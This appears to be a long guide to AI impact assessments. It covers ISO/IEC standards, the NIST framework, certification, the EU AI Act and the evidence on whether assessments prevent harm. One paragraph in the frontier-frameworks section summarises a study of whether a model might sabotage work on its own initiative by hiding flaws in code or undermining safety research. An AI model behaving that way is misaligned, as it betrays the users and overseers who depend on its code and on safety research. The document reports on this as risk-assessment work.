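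7. The visits create a new problem, because employees now write "oxygen, lives alone" in files that contractors can read. That goes back to the assessment team as a new finding.

The seventh step is easy to forget because treating a risk feels like the end of the process. Risk management can also inform the impact assessment earlier. Clause 5.4.1 of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 refers readers to the risk criteria section of ISO/IEC 23894 for help judging a system's risk level, which affects when to assess the system's impacts. A change that calls for a new impact assessment also calls for a new risk assessment.

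If the assessment team already estimated likelihood when it rated its findings, the risk managers should check that estimate and explain any change instead of making a separate one. If two documents give different estimates, someone will eventually quote the lower one.

Harms that are certain to happen fit this exchange badly. If the agent replaces 60 people who used to handle overdue accounts, a risk manager might record "possible industrial action", which is uncertain and could cost the company money, but leave out the 60 lost jobs. The assessment team should send harms like this directly to whoever approves the project.

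### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide from 2023 with four functions: Govern (an organisation's policies and culture), Map (what a system is for and whom it could affect), Measure (testing and tracking the risks), and Manage (deciding what to do about them). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) includes most of the work of an impact assessment in its numbered subcategories, although the framework has no separate step by that name.

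| Function | Subcategories | What the impact assessment can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 4.2, 5.1 | A record of possible impacts, and feedback from people outside the team |
| Map | 1.1, 3.1, 3.2 | Intended uses, benefits, and the costs of errors, including costs that aren't financial |
| Map | 5.1, 5.2 | How likely and how large each impact is, and regular contact with people who can report new ones |
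| Measure | 1.2, 1.3 | Reports of effects on communities, and reviewers who didn't build the system |
| Manage | 1.1 to 1.4 | Evidence for deciding whether to proceed, what to fix first, how to respond and what harm remains |

Map 5.1 is the part of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework that most closely matches an impact assessment. It covers both the likelihood and the magnitude of each impact, so it combines work that ISO/IEC divides between two processes. NIST suggests drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. After completing the Map function, an organisation should know enough about impacts to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

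NIST has also published a table that matches the subcategories to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The table is useful for finding documents that can serve both purposes. Oddly, though, it matches Manage 1.1, the decision on whether development or deployment should proceed, with responsible use, verification and validation, but with none of the entries on impact assessment. If the energy company used the table as a checklist, it could approve the agent without opening the assessment.

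Manage 1.3 lists transferring a risk among the possible responses, but insurance transfers only the financial cost of a harm. Manage 1.4 covers the residual risks to organisations that acquire a system and to its end users. It leaves out other people the system can affect, such as an applicant rejected by a screening tool or a lodger on oxygen whose landlord hasn't paid the electricity bill. The organisation should record the residual risks to them too.

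Organisations can choose which subcategories of the NIST framework to use, and NIST states that the actions aren't a checklist. A customer therefore learns little from a supplier's statement that it follows the framework. The customer could ask to see what the supplier recorded for Map 5.1.

The framework is also changing. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the web edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, but the US government seems to use the term for ordinary AI too. For example, the bank supervisor OCC (2026) applies it to systems that make credit decisions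 or deal with customers.

The draft keeps the four functions, so the overall mapping should still hold, but individual subcategories may be removed. Version 1.0 has a subcategory on the environmental impact of AI models (Measure 2.12) and a category on diversity, equity and inclusion (Govern 3), and both fall within subjects the Action Plan singled out. An organisation that cites subcategory numbers in its assessments should write out what each one covers, or its records may be hard to follow once the numbering changes. It can also keep asking which groups bear a harm, whatever term NIST uses.

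### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers of the most powerful models also use frontier safety frameworks, which start from what a model can do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open unprecedented ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

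Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 shows what this approach can catch. The company examined ways the model might cause a catastrophe on its own initiative, such as by hiding flaws in code or undermining safety research, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. The energy company would be unlikely to think of these risks while assessing its agent, and couldn't test for most of them. An impact assessment also needs a use to examine, but a model that can help build a weapon is dangerous before it has any customers, because someone could steal it.

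A capability threshold doesn't detect more ordinary harms. Suppose a thousand employers use the screening tool, and at each one it wrongly rejects an extra 100 qualified minority applicants a year. Together they would unfairly reject 100,000 people a year, but the model behind the tool would still be far below every threshold, because ranking CVs is not a dangerous capability. The harm comes from the data, the cut-off score and the employers' decision to let software reject people, all of which an impact assessment covers.

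Some harms could escape both a developer's risk framework and a deployer's impact assessment. If one in a million users of a chatbot with 500 million users came to serious harm after growing dependent on it, 500 people would be harmed. That is too few to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and emotional dependence isn't one of the three areas its framework tracks. The framework also used to track persuasion, but OpenAI moved it to other policies in 2025. And because people talk to the chatbot directly, there is no hospital or employer to assess the use. A developer should therefore assess the impacts of its products' main uses as well as test for dangerous capabilities.

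The two kinds of work can still inform each other. The energy company could ask its supplier whether the agent's model has crossed a threshold, and which safeguards would stop working if the company changed the settings. In return, it could tell the supplier, which can't see every use, about anything strange the agent does.

### Reusing other assessments

By the time a team starts an AI system impact assessment, colleagues may already have examined the same system for privacy or security. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 also lists abbreviations for business, environmental, financial and human rights impact assessments. A company that did all of these and the AI system impact assessment separately would describe its system seven times, and the descriptions would probably differ slightly.

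Annex D of the draft contains a coordination guide, an alignment guide and a mapping guide for dealing with this. techUK describes a visual guide, which organisations can modify, for lining up existing assessments with the new one. A team could make a simple version for the disconnection agent:

| Existing assessment | What the team can reuse | What it still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | What data the agent uses, where they come from and who can see them | What happens to a household if the data are lawful but wrong? |
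| Security | Who might attack the agent, and what access it has | What harm can the agent do when nobody attacks it? |
| Human rights | Affected groups, and notes from conversations with them | Does this agent make more mistakes about some of those groups? |
| Business impact | How long the company can manage without the agent | What happens to customers during that time? |

The teams can safely share facts about the agent. The company can keep one description of it, with a version number, and link every assessment to that description. If someone then gives the agent access to payment histories, the company can alert all the teams by updating the description once. The teams can also hold joint meetings, because a patients' group will be more willing to attend one good workshop than four that cover similar ground.

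Ratings are much less safe to copy. A security team may rate the agent "low" because attackers would gain little from it, but that rating doesn't cover the risk to the person on oxygen. The teams should also read each other's conclusions, since these can conflict, and neither team should settle a conflict alone. At the energy company, the privacy team might want to delete medical details after 30 days, while the impact assessment team wants to keep them so that nobody disconnects the household next winter.

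Privacy specialists have already dealt with this difference in viewpoint. ISO/IEC's *Application of ISO 31000:2018 for organizational privacy risk management* (2022) distinguishes the impact on a person whose data an organisation processes from the consequences for the organisation, such as a damaged reputation. This is a good model, but privacy impacts enter the overall risk assessment through their consequences for the organisation, so a grave impact on a person could again be underrated if it has minor consequences for the organisation. The energy company should include both the impact on people and the consequences for itself in its overall risk assessment.

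Existing frameworks are also becoming easier to combine. NIST (2026) finalised version 1.1 of its Privacy Framework on 8 December 2026, partly to help organisations use it alongside the Cybersecurity Framework.

### Should risk management absorb the assessment?

Some organisations will want to go further and make impact assessment part of risk management instead of a separate process. The best argument for this is that risk managers already have regular meetings with executives, a budget and deadlines that people respect. Effects on rights are hard to express in commercial terms, as techUK points out, so the people who control budgets can easily overlook a separate assessment. A single process also makes it less likely that a project will pass one review and fail another.

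Regulators are moving towards considering different kinds of risk together. The OCC's framework for bank examiners puts privacy, compliance, cybersecurity and the risks of relying on models under one set of 16 components. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft guide in October that brings together technology risks, including those from AI. Under the draft, organisations would describe these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so executives can compare them with other risks.

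The argument against merging is that restating harms as risks to the organization hides the people harmed. In financial and reputational terms, harm to a person on oxygen is recorded only as €41,000 and some bad press. Considering risk to the organization's "mission" may help at a hospital or a welfare office, whose purpose is to look after the people it could harm, but it helps less at a company that wants to collect debts cheaply. A merged process also tends to have one set of criteria, and executives who are used to accepting financial losses may accept harm to strangers in the same way.

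The risk management guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 already covers effects on people. It advises organisations to seek dialogue with diverse groups, and to look at how AI interacts with existing patterns in society in ways that affect fairness, employment and human rights. A risk manager who did all of this would be doing much of an impact assessment. But the advice appears under general principles, where a busy department can overlook it more easily than it could a form with a row for each affected group.

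The commentary on the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights allows a company to include its human rights checks in a wider risk management system, provided that the checks cover risks to the people whose rights are at stake as well as risks to the company.

For most organisations, this probably means sharing the administration but judging the consequences for the organisation and for the people affected separately. The energy company can have one list of systems, one calendar and one committee. Each entry on its risk register should describe the two kinds of consequences separately and assess them against separate criteria, and a good result on one should not offset a bad result on the other. The company can test this by setting its own expected costs to zero for a few serious findings. If those findings move down the register, the company is still ranking them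 by what they cost it.

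## Meeting the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001

An organisation can do a good impact assessment without following any standard. It needs to meet ISO/IEC 42001 if it wants to claim conformity, often because a customer has asked for a certificate. Most of the standard covers the wider AI management system, from policy to internal audit. Two short clauses and four controls cover the impact assessment, and an auditor can insist only on what their exact wording requires.

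### What the clauses require

In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, clause 6.1.4 on planning requires an organisation to define a process for assessing what could happen to individuals, groups and societies when it develops, provides or uses AI systems. Each assessment must cover the consequences of deploying the system, of its intended use and of foreseeable misuse, so an assessment that assumes everyone will follow the instructions doesn't conform.

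The assessment must also consider the technical and social setting and the applicable jurisdictions. An employer that uses the same tool to screen job applicants in Ireland and Texas can write a single assessment, but the assessment must cover the differences in the law and in who applies. The organisation must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment. Sharing the result outside the organisation is optional.

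Clause 8.4 requires the organisation to perform impact assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed to occur" and to keep the results of all of them. A team that overwrites last year's file therefore breaks the clause. The standard doesn't specify how long an interval can be or what makes a change significant. A company could meet the wording by planning an assessment every five years, but it would have trouble justifying that interval for a system that changes every month.

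The matching clause on risk assessment, 8.2, applies when significant changes "are proposed or occur". If a supplier replaces the model behind a company's chatbot overnight, a change has occurred that nobody at the company proposed. The company clearly has to repeat its risk assessment, but whether it must repeat the impact assessment is debatable. Clause 8.1 narrows the gap by requiring organisations to review the consequences of unintended changes and mitigate any adverse effects. Using the same triggers for both assessments would be simpler for the company.

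Clause 6.1.2 requires the risk assessment to cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation. A note suggests using an impact assessment for this. An organisation that doesn't follow the suggestion still needs another source for the information, and clause 6.1.4 requires it to consider the impact assessment anyway.

Clause 6.1.3 requires designated managers to approve the risk treatment plan and accept the residual risks, but no clause requires anyone to accept the harms listed in an impact assessment. If a finding never reaches the risk assessment, no one is required to decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

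Annex A contains four controls on impact assessment:

- A.5.2: establish a process for assessing consequences throughout the system's life cycle
- A.5.3: document the results and keep them for a defined period
- A.5.4: assess and document potential impacts on individuals and groups
- A.5.5: assess and document potential impacts on society.

The A.5 controls mostly repeat the clauses, but they add a retention period and make explicit that assessment continues for the system's whole life. A.5.5 is probably the hardest to satisfy, because few project teams know what to write about effects on society. The guidance in Annex B suggests areas such as greenhouse gas emissions, access to loans and jobs, elections and criminal justice. For a tool that reads gas meters, a team could reasonably write one sentence explaining why most of these areas don't apply.

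ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify when in development the first assessment should happen. Under the guidance on designing and developing AI systems in section B.6.1.3, organisations should consider at what stages to perform impact assessments, along with their release criteria and the approvals they need. Read literally, clause 8.4 would let a company schedule the first assessment of a new system for a month after launch. An auditor might object that clause 6.1.4 is about the *potential* consequences of deployment, but the company could reply that no clause sets a date.

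An organisation can remove the doubt by writing a rule into its own procedure, such as "No team trains a model before its first full assessment, and nobody releases a system without a signed one." Clause 9.2.1 requires internal audits to check the organisation's own requirements as well as the standard's, so auditors would have to check compliance with this rule. This also gives a cautious company a reason to keep its procedure vague. Readers can learn a lot about how seriously a company takes its assessments from the number of checkable promises in its procedure.

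### How binding each part is

An organisation that claims conformity must meet all the requirements in Clauses 4 to 10, including 6.1.4 and 8.4, even if its systems are simple or its budget is small.

The controls in Annex A are more flexible. The organisation decides which controls it needs to treat its risks, compares them with the annex to check for omissions, and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. It can exclude a control, for all its AI systems or for a single one, if its risk assessment shows no need for the control or if the control is not required by law or another external requirement.

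Annex B contains guidance on implementing the controls. Its heading labels it "normative", which usually means binding, but the guidance is worded with "should". Organisations must consider the guidance for the controls they have chosen, but they can then reject it, and section B.1 does not require them to document or justify which parts they follow.

A company that excluded all four A.5 controls would still have to do impact assessments, because the clauses require them. Excluding A.3.3, the control on reporting concerns, would have a much larger effect, since no clause requires a reporting channel. A sole trader with no staff could easily justify excluding it, but a company with 5,000 employees would struggle to, especially in the EU, where the Whistleblowing Directive already requires an internal channel.

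A company that includes control A.3.3 may still not protect anyone, because the control only requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system. Section B.3.3 recommends confidentiality, powers to investigate, protection from reprisal and the other functions of a good channel, but doesn't require them. A company that tells staff to email the project lead has a process, but an engineer whose finding the lead deleted won't use it. Clause 8.1 requires organisations to monitor whether their controls are effective, so an auditor can reasonably ask how the company knows that people would use the process. A lack of complaints is poor evidence that they would.

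ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment but doesn't require organizations to protect people who could reveal that an assessment was doctored. This is partly justified because a two-person firm and a multinational can't run the same reporting channel, and national laws on whistleblowing differ. But anyone relying on a supplier's assessments should check how the supplier handles concerns, even if the supplier is certified.

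### What an auditor will ask for

The standard requires documents and records but seldom prescribes their form, so this table lists evidence that a careful auditor might ask to see.

| Requirement | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Define the process (6.1.4, A.5.2) | A written procedure, and project staff who can describe it | Only the compliance department has read it |
| Cover deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse (6.1.4) | Specific entries for all three | The entry on misuse contains only "prohibited by our terms of service" |
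| Take account of context and jurisdictions (6.1.4) | The places, users and laws that the team considered | The team copied the text from an assessment for another country |
| Assess impacts on people and society (6.1.4, A.5.4, A.5.5) | Findings about particular groups, and reasons for any blank entries | The entry on society is "none" |
| Assess at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change (8.4) | A schedule and a change log to compare with the assessments | The assessment describes a model the company no longer uses |
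| Keep the results (8.4, A.5.3) | Earlier versions with dates and authors, and a retention period | Only the latest version survives |
| Consider the results in the risk assessment (6.1.4) | A risk entry for each serious finding, or a recorded reason for leaving it out | The risk register contains only costs to the company |
| Accept the residual risks (6.1.3) | Approval from the designated manager | Nobody approved the harm because it never became a risk entry |
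| Use competent people (7.2) | Records of the assessors' education, training or experience | The newest member of the team got the form because nobody else wanted it |
| Decide when assessments happen (B.6.1.3, guidance) | A development procedure that specifies the stages | Teams start the assessment in the week before launch |
| Provide a way to report concerns (A.3.3, unless excluded) | The channel, a record of cases without names, and the results of a test | Contractors can't open the page |

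Most of these failures cannot be seen in a single document. An assessment can look excellent until the auditor compares it with the change log or asks the risk manager what happened to its most serious finding. Organisations preparing for an audit tend to polish the assessments, but they might do better to check that dates, version numbers and findings agree across their records.

### Checking three assessments

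The energy company from the earlier examples has 30 AI systems. In October 2026, one of its internal auditors checks whether their impact assessments meet the standard. She picks three systems from the company's full list, rather than from the folder of completed assessments, so that her sample can include systems that were never assessed.

| System | Date of last assessment | Last change of model |
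|---|---|---|
| Tool that reads customers' photos of their meters | 3 February 2026 | June 2024 |
| Agent that selects overdue accounts for a visit | 18 May 2026 | None since its launch in June 2026 |
| Customer service agent | 10 March 2026 | 2 June 2026 |

The company's procedure requires an assessment every year, so all three are recent enough. The assessment of the meter tool covers errors on old meters and customers who send a photo of a neighbour's meter. Its most serious finding, that a misread digit could produce a bill someone can't pay, is in the risk register with the same description, and the auditor finds nothing wrong.

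The assessment of the overdue accounts agent is detailed and up to date. One finding is that employees who visit households write medical details in files that contractors can read. The auditor can't find this in the risk register, and the risk manager tells her he assumed the privacy team was dealing with it. The company might have met clause 6.1.4 by recording a reason for leaving it out, because the clause requires only that the company consider the assessment's results. She finds no sign that anyone considered this finding, so she records a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement).

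The auditor finds that the assessment of the customer service agent predates the last model change and describes the old model. The date alone would not prove that the assessment is outdated, because a company that follows clause 8.4 assesses a change before making it.

She next asks who made the change. The log shows that one of the company's engineers requested the new model on 20 May. Because someone proposed the change, clause 8.4 applies if the change was significant. If the supplier had switched the model without warning, she would have to rely on clause 8.1 or 8.2.

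The company's rule is to decide whether a change is significant by rerunning the tests behind its existing findings. If the team had done so in late May and every result had been within the set limits, the March assessment could stand, but the team has no results. The engineer explains that the new model scored better than the old one on the supplier's benchmarks. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether the new model still transfers customers to a person when they mention medical equipment. The auditor records a second nonconformity because the company broke its own rule and had no basis for treating the change as insignificant.

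Clause 10.2 requires the company to correct the problem, which here means running the tests and updating the assessment if necessary. The company must also look for the cause and for similar cases. The cause is the form that engineers use to request a change, which doesn't mention impact assessments. The company checks its other systems and finds four more with the same problem. Adding a question to the form will prevent more future failures than reminding one engineer of the rules.

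The auditor was lucky to find this. When five of 30 systems have out-of-date assessments, a random sample of three would miss all five 57% of the time, and a sample of six would miss them 30% of the time. A clean result from a small sample is weak evidence that the rest are in order. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing systems that change often or could do serious harm, as long as they include a few others so that teams can't predict which systems won't be checked.

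### What a certificate shows

An organisation can declare that it conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 without outside approval. A certificate is more convincing because an outside body has audited the management system and concluded that it meets the requirements within a stated scope.

The organisation sets that scope itself. Clause 4.3 requires it to consider its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties, but a bank could still seek a certificate for the assistant that searches its internal documents and leave out the system that decides who gets a loan. The certificate would be valid, but it would not help someone whose loan application the bank had rejected.

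Within its scope, the certificate shows that the organisation has a process and follows it, at least in the cases the auditors checked, but not that any particular system is safe or fair. The organisation may have found a serious harm, accepted it with the proper approval and kept its certificate. Its top management may not know about the harm. Clause 9.3 lists what managers must consider when they review the management system, including audit results and trends in nonconformities, but it doesn't include the results of impact assessments.

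Large AI developers' certificates differ widely in scope. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced a certificate covering Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025. Microsoft followed in March 2025 with Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and Google's certification covers Gemini in its Workspace office software, among other products. Companies add products over time, so a customer should check the current certificate, not the press release. If a hospital builds a triage tool on one of these services, the supplier's certificate doesn't cover the hospital's own work.

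A customer can learn more by asking for the statement of applicability. Every certificate must identify the version of the statement it is based on, so the customer can check that the supplier sent the right one. The statement shows whether the supplier excluded the reporting channel for staff (A.3.3) or the one for outsiders (A.8.3), and why. The standard requires organisations to make their necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so a supplier may refuse. A large customer can make disclosure a condition of the contract. It should also ask when the last impact assessment of the product it is buying was done, and which model that assessment covered.

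### Rules for the certifiers

A certificate's reliability depends on the audit behind it. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that issue certificates. It came out in July 2025, after the Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft announcements, and adds to an older standard for certifiers of all kinds of management systems. Accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, can use it as their criteria.

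Several rules are meant to keep certifiers from auditing their own advice. Certifiers must not sell a client consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". During an audit, they can point out what the client could improve but can't recommend a specific solution. So the certifier could tell the energy company that its change form doesn't mention impact assessments, but couldn't sell it a better form. Some conflict of interest remains because the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

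Each auditor must have worked full-time for four years or more in data protection or information technology. At least one year of work, inside or outside those four, must have involved AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems. ISO/IEC requires the team as a whole to know about impact assessment, including ISO/IEC 42005. An auditor should therefore be able to recognise a poor assessment.

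The team must also be able to trace incidents that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system responsible. If a household lost power to an oxygen machine, for instance, those auditing the impact assessment should be able to work out whether the team never identified the harm, the risk managers left it out, or someone ignored the agreed response.

The requirements are weaker on knowledge of the people who might be harmed. Auditors must know the client's line of business and its risks, but nobody on the team needs to have worked with patients, job applicants or welfare claimants. Auditors are likely to notice a missing date in an impact assessment more readily than a missing group of people. Experience in auditing AI management systems is also temporarily scarce. Until the end of 2027, certifiers choosing a team leader can accept participation in three information security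 audits instead of three audits of AI management systems.

Clients sometimes want to withhold source code, raw data or records about their controls from the auditors. The certifier has to ask about this before the audit and decide whether it can audit adequately without the material. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client arranges access. A customer reading a certificate could reasonably ask whether the supplier withheld anything.

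The certificate must also state that it doesn't authorise labelling of products, processes or services. A supplier that labels its screening tool "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" is claiming something its certifier never checked.

### Whether it satisfies the EU's AI Act

CEN, a European standards organisation, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026. Standards bodies in 34 countries, including the UK and Switzerland, had until September to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This duty applies only to the standards bodies, so the standard remains voluntary for companies.

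The European adoption does not prove that a supplier's certificate satisfies the AI Act, though some suppliers may present it that way. EU law gives certain standards a "presumption of conformity": authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, a standard gains this status only when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, after checking that it reflects the law.

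The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission decided against relying on ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose and considers the standard's goals and definitions "not aligned" with the requirement. It wrote this before CEN adopted the standard in Europe, but CEN didn't change the text, so the mismatch remains. One likely reason for the mismatch is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk in pursuit of its own objectives, whereas a provider can't choose which of the Act's requirements to meet.

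The Commission asked for a new standard instead. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the result, EN 18286, as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, it became applicable on 14 October 2026 after the Commission published its reference. To get the presumption of conformity with Article 17, the developer of a hiring tool therefore needs to follow EN 18286, even if it has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

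The developer doesn't have to start again for EN 18286. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as aligned with ISO/IEC 42001, and records such as change logs, test results and impact assessments should be useful for both. But the developer should compare its system with EN 18286 requirement by requirement, because an auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 won't have done so.

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor EN 18286 fulfils the requirement for a fundamental rights impact assessment, because that requirement applies to certain users of high-risk systems and EN 18286 is for providers. A city council must still assess how a system could affect its own residents, even if its supplier has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and fully conforms to EN 18286.

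## Judging whether an assessment has worked

A company can finish every assessment on time, pass its audits and still harm as many people as before. Saying that an assessment "worked" can mean any of four results, and a team can achieve one without achieving the next.

| Result | How someone could check | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The team completed the form | Compare the assessments on file with a list of the systems that needed one | Partial counts from a few governments |
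| The form named the harms that matter | Compare it with what outside reviewers, affected people or later incidents bring up | A few small studies |
| The team changed the system | Compare dated designs from before and after | Mostly people's own accounts |
| Fewer people came to harm | Compare similar systems with and without an assessment | Close to none |

The employer with the screening tool could easily count its completed assessments, but to learn whether those assessments had prevented any wrongful rejections, it would need to know how its tools would have behaved without them. Evidence is also scarce for related methods. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, cite a finding that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lack even suggestive evidence that they are usable or effective.

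### Counting completed forms

Canada is a good place to start because its federal departments must publish their assessments. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that amendments from 2023 require them to do so before launch and to include the findings of peer review. An early report, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, cites a newspaper's finding that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board, which wrote the rules. By 2024, the World Privacy Forum had counted 22.

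In November 2025, the government released its first register of federal AI systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. Dividing 22 by 409 gives about 5%, which doesn't show what share of their systems departments assess, because the two numbers come from different years and the register includes systems still in development. The register also includes many tools that probably don't need an assessment. Departments use 86% of the systems internally. The 2023 amendments extended the rules to internal services, but a tool that transcribes meetings makes no decision about anybody.

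To get a real compliance rate, someone would have to decide which of the 409 systems needed an assessment and then look for each assessment. This would be hard to do from the register. Das and colleagues found that it describes the technology but obscures how much discretion staff have and how they deal with uncertainty, and a researcher would need to know both to tell a decision system from an office tool.

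The situation is no clearer in the United States, where federal agencies gave FedScoop varied answers about the April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI. Even a confident "yes" shows only that an agency has put the required practices in place, and an impact assessment is just one of those. Completion is still worth counting, because an assessment can help only if someone carries it out.

### Finding the harms that matter

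In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested three impact assessment templates with 38 students in one 80-minute class. The templates came from Microsoft, the Canadian government and the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. Each team had members playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. Half the teams assessed an imaginary general-purpose video chatbot, and the other half assessed an imaginary one that interviewed job candidates.

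Before and after the exercise, the students chose the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness or safety, for their product. Half changed their choice. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Afterwards, some listed harms, such as job losses, that nobody in the class had mentioned before.

The students had never seen a real version of the product, and the researchers ran no significance tests. No comparison group spent the time talking without a template, so the discussion alone might have had the same effect. The evidence about which harms the students noticed is more convincing. Five students who used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their main concerns, and no one with another template did. Several who used the American template, the only one with a question about children, started to worry about them. A form can prompt people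 to notice a harm, which suggests that they may overlook harms it leaves out.

Better evidence comes from real projects at Stanford University, where a funding programme for AI research began requiring applicants to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they received grants. Applicants wrote a short statement of how their research could harm society, particular groups or the wider world, and what they would do about it. At least two academics from different fields then read the proposal and replied. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) reports on the first year, which covered six large grants and 35 small ones.

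On 26 of the 35 small grants, the panel raised an issue that the applicants had left out. These included 18 of the 25 proposals that the panel approved without asking for a reply. With only the researchers' own statements, about three in four assessments would have had a gap that an outsider could spot. Some of the gaps may have been minor, and nobody knows what the researchers and the panel both missed. But the result is consistent with *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, which says that researchers in general tend to be poor at identifying ethics issues in their own work.

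The people a system affects may notice things that neither group would. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares Canada's published assessment of a visa system with what applicants wrote online. The system sorts temporary visa applications by complexity and can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. In its assessment, the immigration department rated the system Level II, or moderate impact, and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

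The researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums and grouped them by topic. Only about 5%, or roughly 160, were specifically about these visas. In those posts, applicants guessed how much money in the bank would be enough and compared waiting times, one of which was 270 days. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that a second refusal would count against them later.

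Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment doesn't adequately capture the harm of waiting. Their evidence can't show that the sorting system made anyone wait longer, and it may well have shortened the wait for people with simple applications. Reddit users probably aren't typical applicants either. Still, the department could easily test for this harm by comparing waiting times across the groups that the system creates. The form gave staff few chances to raise it, because only nine of its 65 risk questions asked for a written explanation.

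### Changing the system

Bernstein and colleagues also asked the Stanford researchers whether the review had changed anything. They got replies from 23 of the 35 projects with small grants, and 58% of respondents said it had influenced the design of their research. If the projects that didn't reply had changed nothing, the true share would be closer to 40%.

In interviews, the researchers were less definite. Of 16 people, four could name a specific change they had made, including an engineer whose team had rebuilt its research question around privacy. Six expected the review to shape their work but were too early in it to say how. Five saw no effect on their design. The last had already collected the data that worried the panel, so it was too late to change.

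These are people's own accounts of a process that controlled their funding, and the team that ran the process also evaluated it. The researchers had no record of how applicants thought about ethics beforehand, and a few applicants had applied partly because of the review. The panel approved every project, though it first asked 16 of the 41 to respond to its feedback.

Two of the projects show how much a "change" can vary. After the panel asked whether AI tutors would replace teachers, the team building them promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present. Anyone can check that promise by looking at the product. The panel asked another team, which was developing a way to sense stress at work, which design features would stop employers from misusing it. That team eventually promised to explain in its papers how the design protected privacy and why this mattered, which seems unlikely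 to restrain an employer.

The review continued after its first year. The team published its results in the journal *PNAS* and won a foundation's support to expand, according to *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research* (2022) from CASBS, the Stanford research centre that helps to run the review.

In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed using access to health data in the same way. Developers who wanted images from a planned National Health Service collection would first write an assessment, discuss it with a panel of patients and members of the public, and revise it. A committee would then decide whether to give them access. The institute's report is a detailed design for a trial, so it has no results on whether developers would change their products.

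Reviewers for ICLR, a large machine learning conference, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 1,857 flagged papers that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. They could trace 446 of these to a later public version, and they compared the two versions by hand rather than relying on what people said they had changed.

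| What the authors did about the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly changed the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Changed the methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The changes in the last row included getting participants' consent, removing identifying information and adding safety tests. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. That version went to new reviewers, who might never learn of the concern.

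The 17% could be too low, because authors who gave up on a project after a flag wouldn't appear in the sample. It could also be too high, because some authors may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Ethics flags also differ from impact assessments because they are reviewers' objections to finished work.

Some of the gap between Stanford's 58% and this 17% probably reflects the difference between what people report and what they do. The Stanford panel also had two advantages that an organisation can copy. It gave its advice before most of the work had begun, and it withheld funding until it had an answer. A company could do the equivalent by letting a reviewer hold a release and by keeping findings attached to a system when it moves to another team or comes back under a new name.

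### Preventing harm

None of these studies measured whether fewer people came to harm. Kim and colleagues say a proper test of their method would require a randomised study that follows systems for years and compares them with others that had a different check or none. They left such a study for future work.

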